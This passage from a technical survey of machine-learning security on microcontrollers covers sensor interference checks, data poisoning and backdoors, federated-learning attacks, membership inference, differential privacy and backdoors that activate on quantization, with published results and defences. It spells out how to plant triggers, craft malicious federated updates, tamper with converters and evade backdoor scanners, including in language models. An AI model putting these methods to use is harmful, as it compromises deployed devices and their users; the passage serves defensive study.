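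**Cross-checks between sensors** rely on the attacker missing at least one. A laser normally hits a single microphone, whereas a voice reaches them all, yet none of the products that Sugawara and colleagues tested rejected the mismatch. Such a check would stop a narrow beam but might not stop a wide one, and the researchers also succeeded from about 10 metres with a modified flashlight whose beam covered the whole device. Interference through shared power wiring can also reach every sensor at once. Combining different kinds of sensor doesn't fully solve the problem, because the combined result sometimes depends mainly on one of them. Xiao and colleagues rate extra sensors as high in cost, inconvenience and maintenance, a serious drawback for a product built around a chip that costs a dollar or two.

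**Covered pixels** give a camera a built-in way to detect interference. Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels that never receive light, which the camera uses to set its black level. Interference also changes these pixels' values, so Zhang and colleagues measure how much the values vary and raise an alarm above a threshold. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, the error rate on four sensors was between 0.9% and 4.2%. The check took 0.135 milliseconds per picture, compared with 100 to 200 milliseconds for a neural network. The error rate stayed below 10% when the check used only 1% of the rows, about 300 pixel values on one sensor, so the method is plausible for a microcontroller.

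With an error rate of 2.7% at 30 pictures a second, the camera would raise a false alarm almost every second, so Zhang and colleagues suggest a vote over several pictures. They also calculate that an attacker has almost no chance of escaping detection for 30 pictures in a row. This calculation assumes that detection in each picture is independent, but interference weak enough to escape once will probably escape again. Most camera makers don't give developers access to the covered pixels, so the researchers had to imitate them by covering ordinary pixels.

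A designer can also limit what a single false reading can do. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that a voice assistant ask a simple random question before it carries out a command, since an attacker behind a closed window can't hear the question. The owner must also answer it, which is reasonable for unlocking a door but not for turning on a lamp.

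## Poisoned training and what a model remembers

Poisoning, which means putting false examples in the training data, can affect every device that ships with the resulting model, whereas a false signal at a sensor corrupts the readings of only one device. The crudest form of poisoning only makes the model less accurate, and the developer will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to catch because the model works normally until a trigger appears in its input.

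### How a backdoor gets into a model

The altered clips teach the keyword spotter described earlier to respond to a faint tone. If the attacker labels all of these clips "yes", whatever word they contain, only the tone predicts their label, so training adjusts the weights until the network outputs "yes" in response to the tone. The other clips have correct labels, so the network also learns the ordinary words.

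Researchers evaluate a backdoor by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. Developers normally measure only clean accuracy, which an effective backdoor barely changes.

Warden's check on his speech collection would catch most of these clips, since a worker who hears "no" won't type "yes". It wouldn't catch a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the tone only to genuine recordings of "yes". Every label is then correct, but the network may still learn to rely on the tone because it is an easier cue than the word. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model and controls only a few of its crowdsourced recordings. This is plausible, since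 one person could supply 1% of Warden's collection, or 1,058 clips, in eight six-minute sessions.

Poisoning more of the training data makes the trigger more reliable but the attack easier to notice. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026), very high shares of poisoned recordings sharply reduced accuracy on clean inputs. But an attacker may not need many poisoned examples. Huckelberry and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with about 50.

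### A red patch that means "happy"

Butt and colleagues planted a backdoor in a small model that recognises emotions in faces. They picked 3% of the training images at random, pasted a red square of 5 by 5 pixels into the top-left corner of each and changed the label to "happy". When they pasted the same square onto every test image, the attack succeeded about 87% of the time.

They also tried coarser inputs, which store each pixel's colour values with fewer bits. At one bit per value, the success rate fell to about 60%. Butt and colleagues call the effect slight, although 27 percentage points is a fairly large drop. They attribute it to ordinary pictures that, with so few possible colours, happen to have a similar red patch in that corner. Most of these pictures have correct labels, so they weaken the link between the patch and "happy".

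Coarse inputs are still a poor defence by themselves. The trigger worked more than half the time, and a model trained to handle coarse images was right on only about 66% of one-bit images, compared with 91% of the originals.

### Borrowed models and datasets

Small teams often start from a model someone else has trained. Huckelberry and colleagues name MobileNetV1, SqueezeNet and LeNet-5 as common choices in TinyML, because it is hard to design a new network that is both accurate and tiny. The team then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller dataset of its own. The team usually can't inspect the original model's training data. It can inspect a public dataset, but few teams will listen to 100,000 audio clips.

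Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Patronus* (2025) describes attackers who publish models on public hubs with backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a backdoored language model on an unrelated task, and the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that started without a backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Language models are far larger than the models that run on microcontrollers, so the 40% figure may not apply to them.

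In distillation, a common way to make a model fit on a small chip, the developer trains a small "student" network to imitate the answers of a large "teacher". This seemed safer because a student trained only on clean inputs never sees how the teacher responds to the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for four well-known attacks on image classifiers. With a simple patch as the trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 99% in the teacher to 0.1% in the student.

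They then built a backdoor that passes from teacher to student. For the trigger, they search the training images for a pattern that a few per cent already contain, such as a similar 4-by-4 patch in the bottom-right corner. They change the labels of those images to the target class without altering the pixels, so the teacher learns to associate the pattern with that class. The student learns the same association from the teacher's outputs on clean images, because some of those also contain the pattern. An attacker can then use the backdoor by pasting the pattern onto any picture, which worked on 95% to 99% of pictures when tested on the student models.

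The method failed completely when the student's training data left out the target class, and it lowered the larger teacher's clean accuracy by two to four points. But a team that downloads the teacher has no clean copy to compare it with. Other backdoors stay inactive until the developer quantizes the model.

### Checks before installation

Dataset checks look for poisoned training examples. Spectral Signatures, one of the oldest, passes the examples through a trained network and removes those that produce unusual activations for their class. Meta-Sift instead tries to select a clean subset.

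Trigger search works on the finished model. For each class, a method called Neural Cleanse computes the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other inputs to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the pattern is probably a trigger. A keyword model with twelve outputs needs only twelve searches.

Developers can also try to repair a model without finding the trigger. Fine-tuning on trusted data may weaken the backdoor. Neural attention distillation then uses the fine-tuned copy to guide the retraining of the original. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, because some of them may respond only to the trigger.

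Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran about 3,000 experiments. These are their averages over several attacks and four types of network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes:

| Defence | Attack success, 1% poisoned | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 79.6% | 57.9% |
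| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 47.5% | 12.3% |
| Neural attention distillation | 33.2% | 20.5% | 64.5% |

Meta-Sift left the model almost useless here. Yet on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, it was the only defence that worked, with almost no successful attacks and about 71% clean accuracy. Neural attention distillation ruined accuracy on ImageNet. A developer therefore has to test defences on the actual task instead of relying on a published ranking. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. They tested only images, so their findings may not apply to sound or motion data.

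Trigger search found several patch-like triggers in tests but missed a clean-label attack. When the search succeeds, its results can guide the model's repair. *InverTune* (2025) reports that this kind of repair cut the average success rate of one attack on large image-text models to 1.22%, while plain fine-tuning left the models vulnerable.

The case for pruning is weaker. In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), pruning a motion-sensor classifier reduced its clean accuracy and didn't stop the trigger from working. The researchers seem to have fitted the trigger to an already trained classifier, so there may have been no backdoor neurons to remove. A tiny network also has few neurons it can lose without becoming less accurate.

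All this work should be done before installation, because it needs trusted data and far more computing power than the device has. Some of the defences that Abad and colleagues tested didn't finish within ten hours, and some runs used over 300 GB of memory. Huckelberry and colleagues also prefer defences applied during training, since these use none of the device's power. If a backdoor is found after sale, every unit needs an update. The easiest precaution, taken even earlier, is to record who contributed each example and cap each person's share of the data.

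### Learning across many devices

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the raw data. According to *Semi-Supervised Online Learning on the Edge by Transforming Knowledge from Teacher Models* (2025), Google researchers introduced it in 2017. A server sends the current model to many devices, each device trains it on local data, and the server combines the results. In the simplest version, with $K$ devices that each send back a change $u_k$ to a weight $w$, the server computes

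$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k$$

Suppose three devices train a shared model, and one of its weights is currently 0.20. If the devices send updates of +0.02, +0.03 and +0.01, the average is +0.02 and the weight becomes 0.22. An attacker who controls the third device and wants the weight to be 0.80 needs an average change of +0.60. The device therefore sends +1.75, because (0.02 + 0.03 + 1.75) / 3 = 0.60. The attacker needs only a rough guess at the honest updates, since they are so small. By doing the same for every weight, one device can replace the shared model with a backdoored one.

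Robust averaging limits how far a single update can move the result:

| Server's rule | Combined change | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.600 | 0.800 |
| Average with each update capped at 0.05 | +0.033 | 0.233 |
| Median | +0.030 | 0.230 |

Neither rule stops a patient attacker from sending +0.05 every round and slowly pushing the weight up. The median also fails once attackers control most of the devices, and it tends to filter out updates from honest users with unusual data, such as speakers with a rare accent.

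Secure aggregation solves a different problem by hiding each device's update from the server. Every pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. With shared numbers of 5, 2 and 7, the three devices above might send 7.02, 2.03 and −7.25. Each number alone reveals nothing about that device's update, but together they add up to 1.80, the total of the original updates.

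The server then can't see that one update was 1.75, so it can't take a median or apply a cap. Devices could prove cryptographically that their updates lie within a limit, but the proofs take computation and memory that a microcontroller may not have. A simpler compromise is to add up the updates within small groups of devices and compare the group totals. That catches some attacks but hides each user among only a few others.

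### How much microcontrollers learn in the field

Training takes more working memory than inference, partly because the device has to keep intermediate results until it has calculated the weight updates. In *What changes after deployment?*, Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 70 studies of learning on microcontrollers, most of them published after 2023. Researchers often freeze most of the network and adjust only a small final part. The practical uses are modest: teaching a keyword spotter a new word from a handful of recordings, adapting to one person's movements, or correcting a pressure sensor as it drifts. Much of the more ambitious work has been tested only on standard datasets, which have more labelled examples than a real device would get.

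A stronger chip can train a whole small network. In *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller*, Ellis (2026) trained an image classifier with 20,595 parameters and only three classes in about nine minutes. The board costs $15 to $40 and has 8 MB of extra memory. Commercial tools concentrate on anomaly detection. STMicroelectronics' *NanoEdge AI Studio* lets a detector learn the normal behaviour of the machine it monitors, though the company's case study of an engine and a pump describes a demonstration.

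Federated learning on microcontrollers is still at the research stage in 2026. In *Reliable Federated TinyML Deployment for IoT Security*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) report that conventional federated models are often too large and unstable for such chips. Their compressed network-attack detector found 46.7% of attacks at first and 93.85% after they changed how the server adjusted the size of the training steps, but they call these results preliminary. *Towards Family-Grouped Hierarchical Federated Learning on Sub-5KB Models* (2026) is a feasibility study on heart monitoring.

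Training on the device carries its own poisoning risk. If someone shakes a pump while its fault detector is learning, the detector may later treat a real fault as normal. The damage is limited to one device, but no engineer tests the changed model before the device uses it. The device could store the factory weights and a few test inputs, and restore those weights if the new model fails on the test inputs. If training changes only the last layer, the device needs to back up only that layer, which takes little flash.

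### Working out who was in the training data

A trained model can reveal facts about the people whose data it was trained on. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. If a heart-rhythm model was trained on patients from one clinic, confirming that someone's record was in the training set would reveal that they were a patient there.

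Sanjaya and Mishra describe the standard method of membership inference in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026). The attacker collects similar data and trains several "shadow" models on parts of it. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can compare its outputs for those records with its outputs for new ones. Models tend to give more confident and more accurate answers for training records. The attacker trains a classifier to detect this difference and applies it to the real model.

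That difference comes from overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. A very simple attack shows the connection: guess "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly. If half the records tested are members, the share of correct guesses is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy})$$

The benchmark's keyword model has a test accuracy of 92.2%. Even if it got every training clip right, this attack would succeed only 53.9% of the time, little better than random guessing. Against a model with 100% training accuracy and 62% test accuracy, it would succeed 69% of the time. Attacks that use confidence scores can do better. The average success rate can also be low even when the model has learned a few people's clips almost individually, perhaps because their voices are unusual.

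Hiding the scores makes these attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. An attacker who sees only the chosen class can alter a record until the class changes, then use the size of the alteration to guess whether the record was in the training data, since training records often need a larger one. The attacks are also starting to need less computation. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, beat earlier methods, some of which train hundreds of shadow models, with less than 5% of the computation. Hiding the model itself also gives only partial protection. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025), it cut the success of such attacks by 8.3% on average, on hardware larger than a microcontroller.

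### Whether small models memorise less

Small models have less room to store data. The keyword model's parameters fill about 39 KB as 8-bit integers, while the 105,829 clips in Warden's collection would take about 3.4 GB as raw audio. That is less than three bits per clip, too little to contain the recordings. A model can still reveal whether a clip was in its training data without storing the clip. A model that learns from only thirty recordings of one user also has far more room per recording, which makes memorisation a greater risk.

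Experiments confirm that a model's small size doesn't prevent membership inference. Sanjaya and Mishra could detect whether a record had been used to train models on two microcontrollers, even from their power use. The effect of quantization is less clear. Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2025), in *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, propose a way to estimate how much protection a given rounding method provides, because calculating it exactly is very difficult. Until such estimates are routine, a developer should test the final int8 model with membership inference attacks rather than assume that rounding has removed traces of the training data.

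### Rebuilding training data

In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. Huckelberry and colleagues describe the usual approach for images, in which the attacker takes a generator, a network that turns lists of numbers into realistic images, and searches for the list whose image the target model assigns most strongly to a chosen class. An attacker who has the target model's weights can calculate which way to adjust the numbers, but otherwise has to query the model repeatedly.

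The danger depends on what a class represents. In a face-recognition model, each class is one person, so a successful inversion may show that person's face. For a doorbell's "person" class, it would more likely produce a generic figure. The generator also supplies much of the detail, so a sharp picture doesn't prove that the model memorized it. Training methods that weaken the link between inputs and outputs offer some protection, but Huckelberry and colleagues note that one of them reduces model performance.

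Shared gradients can leak much more. A gradient lists how strongly the error responds to each weight, and in federated learning a device may send it to the server. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes $z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ from inputs $x_j$. For one training example with error $L$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

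Dividing the gradient for the weight on $x_j$ by the gradient for $b$ gives $x_j$ exactly. If the gradient for $b$ is 0.2 and those for two weights are 0.06 and −0.10, the inputs were 0.3 and −0.5. For a keyword model with such a first layer, the server could recover all 490 numbers that describe the sound.

Other kinds of layer don't allow this direct division, and a gradient averaged over many examples mixes them together. The attacker then has to search for inputs that would produce the same gradient, which gets harder as the number of examples grows. Even so, gradients can reveal data that never leave the device. Secure aggregation helps because the server receives only the total from many devices.

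### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one record. For every set $S$ of possible models, the training method must satisfy

$$P(\text{model from } D \text{ is in } S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{model from } D' \text{ is in } S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The training software caps the size of each example's gradient, sums the gradients and adds random noise to the total. The device does no extra work during inference, which suits TinyML.

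In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016) measured how much accuracy differential privacy loses on handwritten digits. The second column below shows the greatest certainty that an attacker who starts at even odds can reach about whether a record was used in training. It follows from the definition of differential privacy, ignoring $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Attacker's maximum certainty | Accuracy |
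|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 98.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 90% |

Real attacks usually fall well short of the maximum, so $\varepsilon = 8$ may still help in practice, though the guarantee is almost empty. Private training loses more accuracy on harder tasks. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 81.4% on small colour photos in ten classes at $\varepsilon = 8$, where ordinary training gives about 95%. They used a network far too large for most microcontrollers. Butt and colleagues recommend differential privacy for small devices but don't measure its effect, so TinyML developers must measure it themselves.

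The privacy guarantee must also cover each person's data as a whole. If it covers single clips at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a volunteer who recorded 135 of them is covered at $\varepsilon = 13.5$, which gives almost no protection. Protecting each speaker properly takes more noise or more speakers. Accuracy tends to drop most for people with few similar examples in the data, because the cap and the noise limit what the model can learn from them.

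## Quantization and the backdoors it can switch on

Developers usually measure accuracy and look for backdoors in the 32-bit model, because most tools expect that version, but the device runs the int8 version. Tests on the 32-bit model can miss a backdoor in the int8 model, even though the two normally agree on almost every input. An attacker who chooses the 32-bit weights can work out how each one will round, and can train a model whose backdoor becomes active only after the developer converts it to int8.

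### How rounding can change a decision

With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.1099 equals 5.495 steps, which rounds to 5 and reads back as 0.10. A weight of 0.1101 equals 5.505 steps, which rounds to 6 and reads back as 0.12. Rounding increases the difference between the two weights a hundredfold, from 0.0002 to 0.02.

Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.1101, 0.1099, 0.1101 and 0.1099, and the model reports the wake phrase when the neuron's weighted sum exceeds 0.46. An ordinary sound produces the inputs 1, 1, 1, 1, and the attacker's tone produces 2, 0, 2, 0.

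| Sound | Sum at full precision | Sum after quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4400 | 0.4400 |
| Attacker's tone | 0.4404 | 0.4800 |

Only the tone crosses the threshold, and only in the quantized model. For the ordinary sound, the errors from the two weights that round up cancel the errors from the two that round down. The tone reaches only the weights that round up, so their errors add.

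In a model that no one has tampered with, rounding errors are randomly positive or negative and mostly cancel. For a neuron with $n$ inputs of equal size, the typical total error grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the total of errors that an attacker has aligned grows with $n$. If the ordinary errors are spread evenly within half a quantization step, the attacker's total can be about $\sqrt{3n}$ times the typical one. That is 14 times for a neuron with 64 inputs and 111 times for one with 4,096, so an attacker has a smaller advantage over ordinary rounding error in each neuron of a tiny network.

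The attacker can also spread the change over several layers. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) retrained a ten-layer network to change its answer for a single example. The total change in the weights got smaller as they allowed more layers to change.

### Training a model to change when it is rounded

This attack suits someone who publishes a ready-made model or trains one for a client. The attacker needs a full-precision model that ignores the trigger and a quantized model that responds to it. Let $f$ be the full-precision model, $f_Q$ its quantized version, $x$ an ordinary input with correct label $y$, $x_t$ the same input with the trigger, and $y_t$ the attacker's chosen class. If $\ell$ measures the error of an answer, training minimises

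$$\underbrace{\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\,\ell(f(x_t), y)}_{\text{full-precision model stays clean}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\ell(f_Q(x_t), y_t)}_{\text{quantized model has the backdoor}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each goal counts. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) used an objective of this kind and summed it over several precisions, so that one model would work against developers who choose different bit widths. They adapted quantization-aware training, which developers normally use to protect accuracy.

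The parts of this objective pull the same weights in opposite directions. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) found that training on all the parts at once was unstable, so they split training into two steps. They first trained a model with an ordinary backdoor and noted the integers that its weights round to. They then retrained the full-precision model to ignore the trigger, but kept every weight within the range that rounds to the same integer. With a scale of 0.02, for example, the integer 6 stands for any weight between 0.11 and 0.13. Retraining can move a weight anywhere in that range without changing the quantized model, so the quantized model keeps the backdoor.

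Ma and colleagues used TensorFlow Lite's standard conversion to int8, the format best suited to microcontrollers. The table compares some of their results with those of Hong and colleagues. CIFAR-10 contains small photos in ten classes, Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and the road-sign dataset has 43 classes of German signs. Each cell gives the full-precision figure first, then the 8-bit figure.

| Study | Network and data | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
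|---|---|---|---|
| Ma | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.9% → 93.5% | 0.6% → 99.7% |
| Ma | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% → 92.1% | 0.8% → 99.4% |
| Ma | ResNet18, road signs | 98.7% → 98.7% | 0.3% → 99.8% |
| Hong | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% → 91.4% | 11.3% → 99.2% |
| Hong | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% → 91.2% | 9.2% → 96.6% |
| Hong | MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 41.5% → 40.5% | 0.4% → 96.8% |
| Hong | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 85.7% → 85.7% | 29.3% → 30.8% |

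Two of Hong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models start with attack success rates near 10%, probably because a tenth of the test photos already belong to the target class. Their VGG16 attack failed at 8 bits and worked only with coarser rounding, reaching 96.2% at 4 bits. Ma and colleagues' two-step method had no such failure in any of nine combinations of network and dataset. Ma's team reported the attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team, which confirmed that adjusting the software wouldn't fix it, because the weakness comes from rounding a finished model.

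The attacker doesn't need to know every detail of the conversion. Hong and colleagues found that an attack prepared for a separate scale per channel also worked when the developer used one scale per layer, though the reverse failed. Per-channel scales are the default in common tools, so an attacker would prepare for them.

An attacker can also plant the backdoor without supplying the whole model. In a simulation of federated learning with 100 participants, Hong and colleagues controlled five. After 350 rounds of malicious updates, the trigger worked 81% of the time when the shared model was quantized to 4 bits, but less than 20% at full precision.

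None of these experiments used a network small enough for a typical microcontroller. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so even its int8 weights need more than five times the flash of the NUCLEO board described earlier. MobileNetV2, the smallest network in the table, has over 50 times as many parameters as the benchmark's keyword model. Ma and colleagues also ran their int8 models on a PC. They mostly used an emulator, because the real int8 software took about six seconds per picture there. They expect larger models to be more vulnerable, which agrees with the calculation for single neurons. The attack is plausible on TinyML because the conversion is the same, but its success rate on a model with tens of thousands of weights is unknown.

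### Attacking the converter

An attacker who can alter the conversion software can plant a backdoor without access to the training. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present QuRA, an attack that changes only the code that decides whether each weight rounds up or down. The developer supplies a clean model and a small set of calibration samples, and gets back a quantized model with a backdoor. The altered code could reach the developer through a tampered open-source package, a dishonest conversion service or an employee with access to the build system.

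The malicious code first pastes a small patch onto copies of the calibration samples and adjusts its pixels to push the unmodified model's predictions towards the target class. For each weight, it then calculates which rounding direction helps the backdoor and which preserves accuracy. Where the two agree, it fixes the weight in that direction. Where they conflict, it rounds in the backdoor's favour only the weights that help the backdoor most and harm accuracy least, and it uses the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy. On a 4-bit ResNet-18, a 6-by-6 patch adjusted to suit the model succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 3% for an unadjusted patch.

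The results depend heavily on precision, because at 8 bits each step is small and a wrong rounding changes little.

| Network and data | Success at 4 bits | Success at 8 bits | Clean accuracy at 8 bits, honest → tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 35.1% | 92.1% → 88.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 61.3% | 91.1% → 90.5% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 78.5% | 95.3% | 53.4% → 20.5% |
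| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.5% → 97.2% |

At 8 bits, the two convolutional networks resisted fairly well on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack on ResNet-18 succeeded but cut the model's accuracy by more than half, which any developer would notice. The transformer was vulnerable at both precisions, but few microcontroller models use that design. The tested networks were also far larger than a keyword model. Chen and colleagues argue that the smallest devices may need 4-bit or even 2-bit models, and those would be easier targets. But the benchmark's keyword and person models fit in a few hundred kilobytes at 8 bits, so many TinyML products have no reason to go lower.

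### Why scanners miss these backdoors

A scanner can't find a backdoor in a full-precision model that doesn't respond to the trigger. Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, the trigger search described in the previous section, on nine such models. It found no backdoor in eight of them. It flagged the ninth, but identified the wrong classes and reconstructed the wrong trigger.

Scanning the quantized model instead can be technically difficult. Neural Cleanse refines its guess at the trigger by calculating how each pixel affects the output, and ordinary int8 software doesn't provide those gradients. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five backdoor defences on ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 and road signs. They planted an ordinary backdoor, active at every precision, by adding a small white square to 10% of the training pictures.

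| Precision | Correct detections out of 10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 8-bit | 0 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 4-bit | 1 | 91.0% | 99.3% |

All five defences therefore failed at 8 bits, but four had already failed at full precision. The fifth, Neural Cleanse, had detected backdoors in two full-precision models, so the study shows only one scanner that worked before quantization and failed after it, on two models. Pandey and Ye used the defences' standard settings and acknowledge that tuning might have helped.

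The way Neural Cleanse failed is also suspicious. At full precision, the smallest pattern that produced the target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 across the classes, and this gap revealed the backdoor. At 8 bits, the search returned exactly 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye attribute this to the flat steps that rounding creates, but PyTorch's int8 operations generally don't pass gradients back, so the search may have stopped working. The function they used also normally converts only fully connected layers, and ResNet-18 has only one, so their 8-bit models were probably much closer to the originals than a fully converted microcontroller model would be.

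Ma and colleagues got better results by rebuilding the quantized model in floating point from the rounded weights and their scales. The rebuilt model behaves like the int8 one but provides gradients. Neural Cleanse then detected the backdoor in four of nine quantized models, including both of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks. A TinyML developer with some knowledge of the file format can do this too, since Butt and colleagues rebuilt a model from its file in much the same way to attack it.

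STRIP checks for suspicious inputs rather than suspicious models. It blends an input with many others and tests whether the model keeps giving the same answer, as it would if a trigger dominated the result. STRIP separated triggered from ordinary pictures in a quantized ResNet50, but with 20 blended copies of each input, the Arduino keyword spotter described earlier would need about 6.5 seconds to check one second of sound. The method is more useful in the laboratory, though even there it can reveal a backdoor only if someone presents an input containing the trigger.

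Attackers can also evade these scanners. Ma and colleagues built a backdoor that works only on pictures from certain classes, because most scanners are designed for triggers that work on pictures from any class. The quantized model responded to the trigger 97.5% of the time, and all four scanners they tested missed the backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected most of their original backdoors but missed the target class when they adjusted the trigger to avoid detection.

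Pandey and Ye advise developers to scan the model before quantization, when detection tools work best. That is sensible for ordinary backdoors, but a backdoor activated by quantization passes that scan. A developer who takes a model from a stranger needs to scan it both before and after quantization.

### Defences that change the rounding

Ordinary conversion rounds each weight to the nearest step, which minimises the error in that weight but not necessarily in the layer's output. Suppose the steps are 0.02 apart, two weights are 0.1101 and 0.1102, and both inputs are 1. The correct sum is 0.2203. Rounding both weights to the nearest step, 0.12, gives 0.24, an error of 0.0197. Rounding one up to 0.12 and the other down to 0.10 gives 0.22, an error of 0.0003. Rounding one weight down barely increases the error in that weight, because both weights lie nearly halfway between two steps.

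This gives a defender a way to break up coordinated rounding errors. For each layer with weights $W$ and inputs $X$, the defender looks for rounded weights $\hat{W}$ that keep

$$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$$

small, even if some weights don't go to the nearest step. A defence called EFRAP changes rounding directions in this spirit. Another, called LAC, corrects the activations of each quantized layer so that they match those of the full-precision layer. Both need examples of normal input. Chen and colleagues, whose attack reuses this kind of optimisation, worked with about 1% of a dataset without labels, which came to 512 photos for CIFAR-10. For a keyword spotter, that would be about eight and a half minutes of sound.

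The newest defence, QVec, adjusts the weights before conversion. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, quantize the model once, measure how far each weight moved, and shift the original weight slightly the other way:

$$W' = W - \alpha\,(Q(W) - W)$$

where $Q(W)$ is the quantized weight. Take the weight 0.1101, which rounds to 0.12, and let $\alpha$ be 0.05. The new weight is 0.1101 − 0.05 × 0.0099 = 0.1096, which rounds to 0.10. A weight of 0.118 barely moves and still rounds to 0.12. QVec therefore mainly reverses the weights nearest the halfway point, and it works with a standard converter.

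Yang and colleagues tested these defences against several attacks. The following results are for an 8-bit MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 with Hong and colleagues' backdoor.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 86.4% | Nothing |
| Random noise in the weights | 34.6% | 66.2% | A suitable noise level |
| EFRAP | 1.3% | 88.3% | Normal inputs and control of rounding |
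| LAC | 1.3% | 88.2% | Normal inputs, or an approximation of them |
| QVec | 5.2% | 90.3% | Labelled test data and a choice of $\alpha$ |

No defence was best everywhere. Against the same attack on another network, VGG13, EFRAP left a success rate of 47.5% and LAC left 9.7%, while QVec brought it below 0.4%. However, QVec's results may be optimistic. The published procedure picks the value of $\alpha$ with the lowest attack success rate among those that preserve accuracy, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate.

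Random noise is the easiest defence to apply, and Ma and colleagues recommend it against their own attack. A little noise pushes many weights across a rounding boundary. But they also found that more noise brought the backdoor back for a while by undoing the retraining that had hidden it at full precision. Hong and colleagues added noise as large as the rounding errors, and their trigger still worked about 99% of the time.

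Hong and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning every layer on a small part of the training data, which cut the backdoor's success at 8 bits to 11%, roughly the level expected by chance. Retraining only the last layer wasn't enough. When they adapted a compromised network to a new task this way, the quantized version put 70% of triggered pictures into a single class, though not the one the attacker had chosen. They doubt that many developers have the resources to retrain a whole large model. TinyML is an exception because an ordinary PC can retrain a network with 38,600 parameters. The main obstacle there is getting trustworthy data.

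All of these defences assume that the full-precision model is clean and the converter is trustworthy. If the original model contains an active backdoor, matching its activations will preserve the backdoor. Yang and colleagues state that QVec doesn't apply when the attacker supplies the quantization tool.

### Pruning and compilation

Pruning and low-rank approximation can also switch on a backdoor. Pruning sets unimportant weights to zero, and low-rank approximation replaces a large table of weights with a simpler one that takes less space. Evans and Tanner trained models to behave normally until someone applied one of these methods. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, slightly simplifying the last layer raised the attack's success rate from 10.3% to 98.1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. In the language model Phi-2, pruning 20% of the weights raised the success rate from 32.0%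 to 99.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.5%, so a basic test would have exposed the problem.

Evans and Tanner also calculated how much compression a prediction can withstand. Let the margin $\gamma$ be the gap between the score of the correct class and that of the runner-up, let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the scores can change with the weights, and let $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ be the size of the total change in the weights. The prediction can change only if

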